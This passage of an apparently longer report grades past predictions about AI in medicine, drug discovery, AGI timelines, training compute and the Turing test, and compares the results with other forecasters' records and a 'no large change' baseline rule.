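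Horvitz suggested how many lives could be saved but not by when, so his claim can never be proved wrong. The number of preventable deaths is also disputed. In 2020 researchers led by Benjamin Rodwin of Yale pooled studies in which doctors had reviewed individual deaths, and estimated that about 22,000 deaths a year in American hospitals are preventable. If they are right, software would have to catch nearly every fatal error to save as many lives as Horvitz suggested.

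Later studies of hospital warning systems support Horvitz better than the dispute suggests, partly because the systems also help patients whose decline is nobody's mistake. Epic's sepsis warning performed badly, but others did well:

- **Kaiser Permanente, California (2020).** Software predicted which patients were about to deteriorate, and specially trained nurses checked the alerts before calling the ward. Gabriel Escobar and colleagues compared hospitals before and after its introduction and estimated that it prevented about 520 deaths a year.
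- **Taiwan (2024).** In a randomised trial with nearly 16,000 patients, doctors received a warning when software judged a heart tracing to be high-risk. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group died, compared with 4.3% of the others.
- **Two American health systems (2025).** Sarah Rossetti and colleagues tested software that detects nurses' concern from how often they check on a patient and what they record. In a randomised trial covering more than 60,000 hospital stays, the risk of death was about 36% lower with the software.

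The Taiwanese result only just passed the usual test for ruling out chance, and the last effect is so large that other hospitals need to repeat the trial. Still, these studies measured deaths rather than agreement with doctors. Kaiser's northern Californian region has about 4.5 million members, or about 1/75 of the US population. If every hospital did as well, the country would prevent about 520 × 75, or 39,000, deaths a year. That is a big assumption, because most hospitals don't have a team of nurses to check the alerts. But Horvitz's figure was a reasonable estimate of the potential.

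### Britain's cancer target

In May 2018 Theresa May, then prime minister, set a target for using data and AI to find cancer earlier. By 2033, 50,000 more people a year would be diagnosed at an early stage, and about 22,000 fewer a year would die within five years of diagnosis. Nobody will know the five-year outcome for people diagnosed in 2033 until 2038.

The early-diagnosis target is off track. In England, the share of cancers found at stage 1 or 2 rose from about 55% before the pandemic to a little under 60% by the mid-2020s. With roughly 300,000 cancers diagnosed a year, a rise of five percentage points means about 15,000 more people diagnosed early each year, less than a third of the target about halfway to the deadline. Lung screening probably contributed more to the rise than AI did.

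The House of Lords committee, which reported a month before May's speech, was more concerned with the state of the data. It urged the National Health Service to digitise its records in consistent formats by 2022. About 90% of English hospital trusts had electronic records by late 2023, but they used many different systems. The committee had identified a real obstacle, since MD Anderson's Watson adviser had failed partly because it was not connected to the hospital's own records.

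### Drug discovery

Companies that used AI to find drugs also set ambitious goals. The Utah company Recursion aimed to find treatments for 100 genetic diseases by 2025. By the end of that year it had no approved drug and fewer than ten in clinical trials. In 2017 the British company Exscientia said it could produce drug candidates in about a quarter of the usual time and at a quarter of the cost. It found one in 12 months instead of the typical four and a half years, but its partner dropped the drug after the first human trial.

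Faster discovery shortens only the first stage of the process. If finding a candidate takes 4.5 years and testing it takes 7.5, cutting the first stage to a quarter of its length reduces the total from 12 years to 8.6, a saving of 28%.

Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate drug for lung scarring, rentosertib, which it chose in early 2021. It gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last stage before approval, on 9 September 2026. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib, which chemists designed with the help of physics simulations and machine learning, had already reached Phase 3 in 2023. The lead investigator of the rentosertib trial expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, so patients may not get the drug until nearly a decade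 after its discovery.

### Grades

Accenture's forecast can't be scored, and neither can McKinsey's figure for knowledge work. The six claims that had come due and could be scored earned 3.5 of a possible 6 points, or 58%. All six are about sales, products or use.

| Claim | Source | Year | Wording | Due date | Grade | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson will bring in $10 billion a year | Rometty (IBM) | 2013, published 2014 | Plan | 2023 | Miss (0) | Too high |
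| Watson will bring in $1 billion a year | IBM | 2013, published 2014 | Plan | 2018 | Cannot be scored | Not applicable |
| AI in healthcare will be a $6.6 billion market | Frost & Sullivan, repeated by Accenture | 2016 | Outside prediction | 2021 | Hit (1) | Slightly too low |
| AI could help manage populations' health and answer patients' questions | Frost & Sullivan | 2016 | Potential claim | 2025 | Hit (1) | None |
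| AI could cut treatment costs by as much as 50% | Frost & Sullivan | 2016 | Potential claim | None | Cannot be scored | Not applicable |
| Systems that catch errors could save tens of thousands of patients a year | Horvitz | 2016 | Potential claim | None | Cannot be scored | Not applicable |
| Recursion will find treatments for 100 genetic diseases | Recursion | 2016 | Plan | 2025 | Miss (0) | Too high |
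| A billion people will interact with Watson | Rometty (IBM) | 2017 | Plan | 2017 | Cannot be scored | Not applicable |
| Watson will affect 20,000 cancer patients | Rometty (IBM) | 2017 | Plan | 2017 | Hit (1) | Too low |
| Watson for Oncology will cover 80% of cancers | IBM | 2017 | Plan | 2017 | Partial (0.5) | Too high |
| AI could save US healthcare $150 billion a year | Accenture | 2017 | Potential claim | 2026 | Cannot be scored | Very probably too high |
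| AI could produce drug candidates in a quarter of the time and at a quarter of the cost | Exscientia | 2017 | Potential claim | None | Cannot be scored | Not applicable |
| AI will save healthcare $52 billion | ABI Research | 2018 | Outside prediction | 2021 | Cannot be scored | Probably too high |
| AI will save healthcare more than $150 billion | Frost & Sullivan | 2018 | Outside prediction | 2025 | Cannot be scored | Probably too high |
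| About 22,000 fewer people a year will die within five years of a cancer diagnosis | UK government | 2018 | Plan | 2033 | Not yet due; off track | Too high so far |

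## General AI and computing power: the House hearing of June 2018

Most of the wrong predictions about jobs, vehicles and medicine came from people who expected too much or expected it too soon. If every error had been of that kind, legislators could have discounted everything they heard. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a good test of whether predictions also erred in the other direction, because most of the witnesses who discussed it gave Congress a minimum time until its arrival.

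Barbara Comstock, who co-chaired the hearing of 26 June 2018, opened it by calling AGI "decades away". AI researchers typically gave the same answer in surveys in those years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI then argued that AGI might come sooner than people commonly expected, but he supported this with a forecast of computing power that turned out to be far too high. Experts at another House hearing that year had instead underestimated progress in AI conversation, with a forecast that was at least 13 years too late.

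### What the speakers meant by AGI

In the record from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Brockman defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". His written examples were starting companies, making business deals and writing books. When Representative Randy Weber of Texas asked him to explain the phrase, Brockman added cleaning up disaster sites and acknowledged that researchers did not entirely agree on a definition. In her written answers after the hearing, Fei-Fei Li advised against focusing on AGI, partly because there was little consensus that separating it from AI made sense.

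Comstock used "AGI" in two ways. She first defined it as intelligent behaviour across a range of cognitive tasks, and contrasted it with a poker program that could not park a car. A chatbot of 2026 arguably meets that definition. But she then said that machines with human intelligence were decades away, so her prediction should be graded on that stricter meaning.

Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, said that general AI was unlikely to be fully achieved "for decades if at all". His written statement attributes this view only to "some observers". GAO had drawn on a meeting of 21 experts in July 2017. Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist, remarked that opinions on AI were a little dated after even a year.

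Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University, who had worked on AI for over 40 years, missed the hearing because of a medical emergency, but the committee published his statement. He described AGI as an "aspirational goal" that researchers should approach one component at a time, and compared his more impatient colleagues to people pursuing gold at the end of a rainbow. He called it a "still distant goal" in later answers, but never gave a date for reaching it.

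Oren Etzioni, who ran the non-profit Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had been equally doubtful in February. In *Written Testimony of Oren Etzioni* (2018), he described superintelligence as over-hyped and compared the champion Go program AlphaGo to a savant that could do nothing else. In person, he put human-level intelligence at "20, 25 years and beyond", according to the transcript, *Game Changers* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2018).

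Brockman argued that AI depends on data, computing power and algorithms, and that the first two were quickly becoming less of an obstacle. Because nobody knew whether more computing power, with modest improvements in algorithms, would be enough for AGI, he said, "we can't confidently rule it out". He had become more open to an early date since telling senators nineteen months earlier that AGI was ten to a hundred years away.

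His claim can't be scored because almost any outcome fits it. AGI did not arrive in the five years that he said were too foggy to predict. But if "can't rule it out" meant a 10% chance, his Brier score for those years is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, against 0 for someone who thought AGI impossible. One outcome isn't enough to tell which of two such similar forecasters is better.

### A lower bound that failed

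At the February hearing, Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky, who had worked at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1990s, asked four witnesses how many years away AI was from passing the Turing test. As Carbonell described the test, a person briefly questions two hidden respondents and tries to tell which is the machine.

Amir Khosrowshahi of the chipmaker Intel answered "Twenty-plus". Ian Buck of Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers were using, said "decades" and compared the question to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Charles Isbell of Georgia Tech joked that it would happen the day after he died. Only Etzioni expected machines to pass much sooner, because he considered the test a measure of human gullibility.

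Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a test of this kind and reported the results in March 2025. Judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without that instruction, they picked it 36% of the time.

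Massie asked about a machine that people could not recognise as a machine in conversation. The 2025 result meets that standard, so Khosrowshahi and Buck were wrong. Some researchers want a stricter version of the test, and longer conversations or expert judges would make it harder. We can grade the prediction before 2038 because it gave a minimum of 20 years and the event took about seven. That is a delay factor of 0.35 or less. No other prediction graded so far has a delay factor clearly below 1.

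### Seventeen doublings

A month before the June hearing, OpenAI had published *AI and Compute*, a study by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, a total increase of 300,000 times. (A training run is the long calculation in which a model learns from data.) In the transcript from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Brockman tells members that OpenAI expected this to continue for the next five years with existing types of hardware. Five years is 60 months, so the forecast growth is

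2^(60 / 3.5) ≈ 2^17.1 ≈ 145,000

times. Brockman did not state this figure, but he clearly meant growth on that scale. He compared the past increase to a phone battery that once lasted a day and now lasted 800 years, and said that five years later it would last 100 million years. Multiplying 800 years by 145,000 gives 116 million.

The largest training run in OpenAI's study was for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in October 2017. OpenAI put it at about 1.6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and Epoch AI later estimated 3.4 × 10²³. The largest known run by mid-2023 was for OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 60 to 130 times as many as AlphaGo Zero, depending on which estimate is used for the earlier program.

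That comparison may be too harsh, because AlphaGo Zero used an unusually large amount of compute for its time. Epoch AI fits trends through many models, so a single outlier matters less. It found that training compute for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024.

| Measure | Growth over five years | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, at the 18-month doubling that Brockman cited | 10 times | 3.3 |
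| Largest known run, late 2017 to mid-2023 | 60–130 times | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI's trend for leading models | 1,000–3,000 times | 10–12 |
| Brockman's spoken forecast | 145,000 times | 17 |

Even on the more generous measure, the forecast was about 50 times too high. Including better algorithms doesn't close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, which is a 180-fold gain over five years. Multiplying that by the growth in the largest runs gives a combined increase of roughly 11,000 to 23,000 times. In any case, Brockman had mentioned improvements in algorithms separately.

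The forecast should have looked doubtful on cost alone. According to *AI and Compute*, the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 cost single-digit millions of dollars. Suppose it cost $5 million, and that chips would do five times as much computing per dollar after five years. A run on the forecast scale would then have needed hardware worth

$5 million × 145,000 / 5 = $145 billion

That is roughly what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent on all their buildings and equipment in 2023. Developers could have reduced the bill by training for longer, but not by nearly enough. The early growth had been fast partly because researchers started from very small budgets, and nobody can keep multiplying spending by a thousand. Amodei and Hernandez had cautioned that past trends were not enough to predict how long the growth would last.

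Growth continued after 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 1,500 to 3,000 times as many as AlphaGo Zero. If computing power grew four to five times a year from there, the largest run would reach Brockman's level around 2028, after twice the time he allowed. These dates are rough because companies now publish little about their training runs, but almost certainly no run had reached that level by December 2026.

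### The written version

Brockman made a more cautious forecast in the written statement he submitted on the same day. He wrote that current computing methods allowed for "substantial increases in compute each year for at least the next five years". He also wrote "We expect this trend to continue", but that sentence follows a remark that data and computing power were becoming less of a bottleneck, so it may not refer to the 3.5-month doubling.

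Brockman's written forecast was correct. Growth of at least 60 times in about five years is substantial, and several times the growth expected from Moore's law. No known training run clearly used more computing power than AlphaGo Zero's until OpenAI trained GPT-3 for release in 2020, so a strict reader could object to "each year". But Brockman wrote about what the hardware would allow, and developers could have built larger systems in 2018 and 2019 if they had chosen to spend the money.

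The witness presented two versions of a prediction that morning, both based on the same data. The spoken version was easier to remember and picture, but it turned out wrong, while the vaguer written version turned out right. A legislator who took from the written version only that computing power would grow much faster than Moore's law would have been well prepared for the next five years.

Brockman also wrote that OpenAI was tracking more than 45 start-ups building new AI chips. Most of the growth instead came from Nvidia and from Google's in-house chips.

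Weber made a more modest computing forecast at the hearing. He said the Department of Energy expected to field "exascale" supercomputers, which perform at least a billion billion operations a second, by 2021. Engineers installed the first, Frontier, in Tennessee in 2021, but it did not pass that speed in the official test until May 2022. The grade is partial, with a delay factor of 1.1. This forecast, which came from government engineers with a budget and a supplier, was far closer than the one a researcher made by extending a curve.

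### Who gained from being believed

OpenAI had an interest in persuading people that computing power might lead to AGI. It was a non-profit that had to attract donors and compete for staff with much richer companies, and if its argument was right, money could buy progress. In 2019 it set up a company that could take outside investment, and Microsoft put in $1 billion. When Comstock asked in writing who should do AGI research, Brockman recommended less conventional institutions and described how OpenAI had structured itself to suit the work.

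The sceptics had interests too. Intel's witness asked Congress to regulate AI with a "light touch", and Etzioni agreed. Light regulation is easier to defend if human-level machines are decades away. GAO had the least to gain of anyone who gave a date, though its date came from outside experts, some of whom worked in industry.

Brockman's main request was for governments to measure progress in AI, so that they could rely on forecasts instead of intuition. Epoch AI, founded in 2022, now does some of this work, and its measurements show that his forecast was wrong.

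### Brockman's other technical predictions

OpenAI had one plan with a near date. The day before the hearing, it announced a system that played the team video game Dota 2, and Brockman wrote that it aimed to face top professionals at the world championships in August. The system played two matches there and lost both. The plan was only to play, so this counts as a hit, though an easy one. The system beat the reigning world champions the following April.

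Brockman gave no dates for his broader predictions, but he wrote about "next generation" systems and "the next step", which suggest years rather than decades. December 2026 is therefore a reasonable deadline, and it must apply to all of these predictions, whether or not they came true.

In his 2016 testimony, Brockman told senators that AI was moving from narrow systems to general ones, which would perform many tasks and improvise when they ran into problems. This was correct. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple code after seeing a few examples, with no retraining. By 2026 a single model could also read images, operate a computer and work on research mathematics.

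Other experts did not expect this so soon. In February 2018 Etzioni told Massie that a system that could work across many tasks without being retrained by hand would be a major breakthrough, and that researchers were "very far" from building one. GPT-3 appeared 27 months later. Carbonell said that a person who can drive a car can soon drive a van, whereas AI systems had to learn each new task from scratch. He called transferring learning between tasks a small but important step towards AGI.

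**Less reliance on labelled data.** Much of the AI of 2018 learned from examples that people had labelled by hand, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". Etzioni expected the use of this method to keep growing over the next five or ten years. Brockman expected new systems to learn from unlabelled data, or to create their own data through simulation. He mentioned a recent OpenAI model trained on 7,000 books. This was the first GPT, an ancestor of ChatGPT, published two weeks earlier. He gave it only one sentence and spent much longer on the video game.

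He was right. Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, and many then improve by attempting problems whose answers a computer can check. AI companies still pay large numbers of people, including doctors and lawyers, to write and judge answers, but their work makes up a tiny part of what the models learn from.

**Science and design.** Brockman expected AI to devise and perform experiments, and to help design drugs, software and computer hardware. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had designed about 36,000 reactions and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Rentosertib, a lung drug that Insilico found with AI, is in Phase 3 trials. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, although people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code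 changes. These predictions count as a hit because they were for help with design, not full automation.

**Surgery and city-wide fleets.** The same list included surgery safer and more precise than a human surgeon's, and systems to direct thousands of self-driving cars and drones across a city. In 2025 a robot at Johns Hopkins University carried out the main steps of gallbladder removal without help on eight organs from dead pigs, but it worked more slowly than a surgeon. Waymo had about 3,700 driverless taxis in late 2026, but they were spread across 15 cities. This part of the list is therefore a miss. As in the jobs forecasts, work with text and data proved easier to automate than work with physical objects.

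### AGI dates in late 2026

Expectations have changed a lot since Comstock spoke. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing whether a model limited to what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

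Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, uses an easier standard, "Minimal AGI", which is roughly an agent that can do the cognitive tasks an ordinary person can. Digg reported in November that he put the chance of this before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%. Legg has changed his mind less than most, as he had already published a forecast in 2011 for human-level AI centred on the late 2020s.

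Both men help run a company that sells AI, so their forecasts need the same caution as OpenAI's in 2018. The newsletter Nimitz Tech reports that Representative Nancy Mace of South Carolina, who chaired a House hearing in September 2025, was unsure whether AGI was imminent or decades away.

No system meets Brockman's definition yet. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, up from 2.5% for the best agent a year earlier. That is still less than "most" of the work, and the index covers only jobs that people can do from a computer, which leaves out economically valuable work such as caring for patients, building houses and cooking.

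"Decades" means at least 20 years, so Comstock's claim will be a miss if machines reach human-level intelligence before June 2038. To meet Brockman's definition, machines would have to outperform people, without close supervision, at work that accounts for more than half of the economy's value. If Hassabis is right and AGI arrives around the end of 2028, Comstock's delay factor will be about 0.5.

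All three lower bounds on AGI are unresolved. We mark them off track because AI has improved so fast since 2018 that AGI now looks more likely than not to arrive within the remaining eleven and a half years. That judgement could easily be wrong, because the vehicle forecasts show how long the last part of a task can take, and much more would remain to be done if AGI were defined to include physical work.

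### Grades

The ten claims that can be scored earned 6.5 points, or 65%. This figure is generous because Brockman's four broad technical predictions had no stated deadline.

| Claim | Source | Year | Wording | Due date | Grade | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is moving from narrow systems to general ones | Brockman | 2016 | Outside prediction | 2026, implied | Hit (1) | None |
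| Machines will not pass the Turing test for 20 years or more | Khosrowshahi (Intel) and Buck (Nvidia) | 2018 | Lower bound | 2038 | Miss (0) | Too late; delay factor 0.35 or less |
| Machines will pass the Turing test much sooner than that | Etzioni | 2018 | Outside prediction | Well before 2038 | Hit (1) | None |
| Human-level intelligence is 20 to 25 years away or more | Etzioni | 2018 | Lower bound | 2038 | Not yet due; off track | Possibly too late |
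| AGI is decades away | Rep. Comstock | 2018 | Lower bound | 2038 | Not yet due; off track | Possibly too late |
| General AI is unlikely for decades, if at all | Persons (GAO) | 2018 | Lower bound | 2038 | Not yet due; off track | Possibly too late |
| AGI is a distant goal | Carbonell | 2018 | Lower bound | None | Cannot be scored | Not applicable |
| AGI could come sooner than commonly expected | Brockman | 2018 | Potential claim | None | Cannot be scored | Not applicable |
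| Training compute will keep doubling every 3.5 months | Brockman, spoken | 2018 | Outside prediction | Mid-2023 | Miss (0) | Too high; delay factor at least 1.7 |
| Hardware will allow substantial increases in compute each year | Brockman, written | 2018 | Potential claim | Mid-2023 | Hit (1) | None |
| The Department of Energy will field exascale computers | Department of Energy, reported by Rep. Weber | 2018 | Plan | 2021 | Partial (0.5) | Slightly too early; delay factor 1.1 |
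| OpenAI's system will play top Dota 2 professionals | Brockman | 2018 | Plan | August 2018 | Hit (1) | None |
| New AI systems will rely less on labelled data | Brockman | 2018 | Outside prediction | 2026, implied | Hit (1) | None |
| AI will devise experiments and help design drugs, software and hardware | Brockman | 2018 | Outside prediction | 2026, implied | Hit (1) | None |
| AI will operate better than surgeons and direct thousands of vehicles across a city | Brockman | 2018 | Outside prediction | 2026, implied | Miss (0) | Too early |

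## How other forecasters of the same years did

The groups of claims covered so far scored from 9%, for company launch dates and adoption forecasts, to 65%, for general AI and computing power. Those rates don't show who was good at forecasting, because some questions are much harder than others. The results of other people's dated predictions from the same years give some idea of what was achievable.

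### Rodney Brooks's lower bounds

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a cofounder of the robot maker iRobot, published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, which he has graded every year since. He marked a date NET ("no earlier than") if he thought something would not happen before then, BY if he thought it would have happened by then, and NIML ("not in my lifetime") if he did not expect it before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well" but were slightly too optimistic overall.

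Of the 39 dates in Rodney Brooks's tables for cars and AI, 32 are lower bounds, marked either NET ("no earlier than") or NIML ("not in my lifetime"). Nine of the lower bounds on cars have either failed already or come due by the end of 2026, and eight held. One was close, because he expected no driverless taxi service in a major American city before 2021 and Waymo opened one in October 2020, though in the suburbs of Phoenix.

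The ninth prediction was that no driverless taxi service would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked in a major American city before 2032. Brooks concedes that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this" eight years early. He does not count the prediction as a miss, because remote staff help the cars, and it is commonly believed that they do so every few miles. But California's figures for the third quarter of 2026 imply about one request for help per 100 passenger miles. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he also agreed to count Waymo's kind of service towards a different prediction, which concerned 50 cities. By that standard the taxi prediction is a miss, with a delay factor of about 0.5.

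Language models did not break any of his lower bounds, mainly because he set none for writing, programming or mathematics. Most of his AI dates are about robots. He expected that before 2025 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house, and that before 2026 none would demonstrate one that could get around almost any American home. Both bounds held.

Brooks predicted that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as that thing, though he admits that he had no idea what it would be and was lucky with the date. Counting them is generous because language models are a form of deep learning, so the prediction as he worded it is still open.

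He may have graded another prediction too harshly. He expected a conversational agent with long-term context to be in use in 2025, and graded this as too optimistic because language models had no lasting memory. But OpenAI had by then given ChatGPT a limited memory of earlier conversations.

### Forecasts for the next twelve months

The investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth started the State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, in 2018. Each edition ends with predictions for the next year, which the following edition grades. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) has the full list. Of the eight predictions from 2018, three were right, one was partly right and four were wrong, which is 44% if the partial hit counts as half.

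Benaich and Hogarth correctly predicted a research breakthrough in China, DeepMind's success at the video game StarCraft, and a major research institution keeping important work secret because of geopolitical concerns. They were partly right that deep learning would continue to dominate discussion. They were wrong to expect positive trial results for a drug found with machine learning, more than $5 billion of American and Chinese takeovers of European machine-learning companies, a government veto of such a takeover, and a trade dispute over access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers.

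A stricter grader would give a lower score, 31% if the hits on secrecy and a Chinese breakthrough were both changed to partials. The evidence for the secrecy prediction includes OpenAI's decision to withhold its language model GPT-2, but OpenAI was worried about misuse, such as fake news, not geopolitics. The Chinese breakthrough was a win in a video-recognition contest and a very fast training run.

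Two of the predictions that missed were too early. Chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022, a delay factor of about 4, and Insilico reported good mid-stage trial results for its lung drug in late 2024, a delay factor of about 6.

Eight predictions are too few to show much about skill. The State of AI Report (2026) gives an overall score of 57% for all 69 predictions graded so far. Among those from the years up to 2024, predictions about what companies would do scored highest (75%), and predictions about investment and geopolitics scored lowest (38% each).

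Excluding lower bounds, the sample of testimony and company claims contains ten predictions with deadlines within about 14 months. They scored 45%, almost the same as the investors' 44%.

Individuals who forecast a year ahead had similar results. In *Forecasts reviewed*, the writer Calum Chace scored his forecasts for 2018 at 50%. One of his correct forecasts, that companies outside the technology industry would "work hard to deploy AI", was almost certain to come true. Miles Brundage stated probabilities, which was less common. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), his Brier score was 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have scored by answering 50% every time. He did best where he could extend a numerical trend, and worse where he had relied on a few optimistic experts.

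### What researchers expected in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of every researcher who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of the 1,634 replied, giving probabilities for when AI would be able to do 32 tasks and several occupations. The paper combines their answers into one forecast curve for each task or occupation. Each date below is when that curve reaches 50%.

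| Task | Even chance by | Position in December 2026 | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | A program beat leading professionals in 2019 | Slightly too late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Early 2022 | Robots fold clothes, but more slowly | Too early |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | Early 2026 | Done by 2023 | Too late |
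| Drive a truck | 2027 | Small driverless fleets, mostly in Texas | Not yet due |
| Work as a retail salesperson | 2031 | Not done | Not yet due |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | No known case | Not yet due |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Done in 2025 | Far too late |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | Not done | Not yet due |
| Prove publishable new theorems routinely and without help | About 2060 | Largely done in 2026 | Far too late |

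The largest errors are in mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam paper, on which the best student got 90. The delay factor is about 0.3. A year later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, November 2026). The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). "Largely done" is a fair verdict, because Alpöge guided the early work and the survey's task also required the machine to choose its own theorems. Even so, the researchers expected this to take more than 40 years, and it took about ten.

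Levermore (2023) checked all 32 tasks in February 2023, before most of these surprises. He judged that AI had done ten, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if they had put every date 1.5 times further away (0.27) or brought every date forward by the same factor (0.29). As a group, they were therefore about right on the overall pace.

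The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks AI would manage first. A forecaster who gave all 32 tasks the same 31% chance would have matched their score of 0.21, although nobody could have known in advance that 31% was the right figure. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing and programming, and slower in robotics and games. Some tasks may have been late only because little effort went into them. The researchers gave AI an even chance of outplaying the best humans at the game Angry Birds by 2019, but in 2023 Levermore found no sign that it had done so.

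Respondents' long-term forecasts depended on how Grace and colleagues worded the question. They put the even-chance date 45 years away when asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 122 years away when asked the same about every occupation. A legislator could have quoted either number as the view of the field. The 2019 follow-up in Horowitz (2022), *Forecasting AI Progress*, resurveyed some of the same people and found that they now gave earlier dates for several near-term tasks. The full group surveyed that year still gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2060.

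### Official employment projections

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment ten years ahead and later publishes the errors in those projections. Its projections for 2014 to 2024 came out in December 2015, four months after Forrester's forecast of a net loss of 9.1 million jobs. The bureau's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that it correctly projected growth or decline for 86% of 22 broad occupational groups.

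That is less impressive than it sounds, because only four of the 22 groups shrank. A guess that all of them would grow would have been right for 82%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry Projections Evaluation* puts the agency's success for industries at 69%, or 11 of 16 sectors. The agency had expected manufacturing, utilities, information and the federal government to lose jobs, but all four gained them. Only mining shrank, so a guess that every sector would grow would have done better, with 15 of the 16 right.

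For occupations, the bureau applies a harder test by comparing its projections with the assumption that each occupation keeps its share of total employment. The projections were more accurate than that assumption for 475 detailed occupations and less accurate for 345, and their total error was 7% smaller. The bureau correctly projected that office and administrative support would lose share, but it projected less than a third of the fall.

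The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 149.1 million jobs outside farming, which was 6% below the actual figure of 158.6 million. By contrast, in the four earlier rounds summarized in the bureau's *Industry Projections*, job growth was always slower than projected, largely because of the 2008 recession.

Even a 6% error is well below Forrester's error of about 16%. The statisticians did better by assuming that the labour market would keep changing at roughly its usual rate.

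### Why the scores can't be ranked

| Forecasters | Horizon | Who graded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, on cars | Mostly 3 to 9 years | Regraded here from his evidence | 8 of 9 lower bounds held |
| State of AI Report, 2018 | 1 year | Its own authors | 44% |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2016 | About 6 years when checked | Levermore, an outsider | Brier score 0.21 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 10 years | The bureau | Direction right for 86% of groups |

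People who grade themselves can choose the most favorable reading of their own words, as Brooks did with the taxis. The bureau has less room to do this because it checks numbers against numbers, but it still chose the model to compare itself with.

The predicted events also differed in how unusual they were. Most occupations grow in most decades, but very few governments veto a technology takeover in a given year. The State of AI Report comments on its own record that predicting that "nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing".

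*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) tested nine features of a forecast and found that only the method and the horizon, or how far ahead the forecast looked, had a significant effect. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that, in that research, about 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of those for later dates. A forecast counted as a success if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast period, so a ten-year forecast could be three years late. The same allowance would raise only two grades in this report's sample, Kalra's for cars in 2020 and the Department of Energy's for exascale computers. The other events that missed their dates came much later or have still not happened.

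Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and found that accuracy did not fall further as the horizon lengthened. Forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and forecasts about the economy were the least accurate of any subject, which suggests that the growth forecasts of Accenture, PwC and McKinsey may fare poorly.

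In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. According to Kott and Perconti, Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications were correct, but under half of those in other fields. Kahn and Wiener had said that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the list. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, reports that about 45% came true and called the forecasts extremely overconfident.

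### Betting on no large change

The simplest rival to all of these forecasters is a rule that no large change will happen by the date. It means answering "no" to every claim that something will happen, and agreeing with every lower bound. A partial grade earns the rule half a point. On the 64 claims in the sample that were due and scorable, it would have done much better than the people who made them:

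| Subject | Claims | Forecasters | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, growth and AI spending | 4 | 25% | 75% |
| Jobs lost and created | 10 | 30% | 90% |
| Vehicles, at hearings | 15 | 57% | 70% |
| Vehicles, companies and consultancies | 13 | 23% | 92% |
| Medical diagnosis | 6 | 42% | 58% |
| Watson, medical markets and drugs | 6 | 58% | 42% |
| General AI and computing power | 10 | 65% | 25% |
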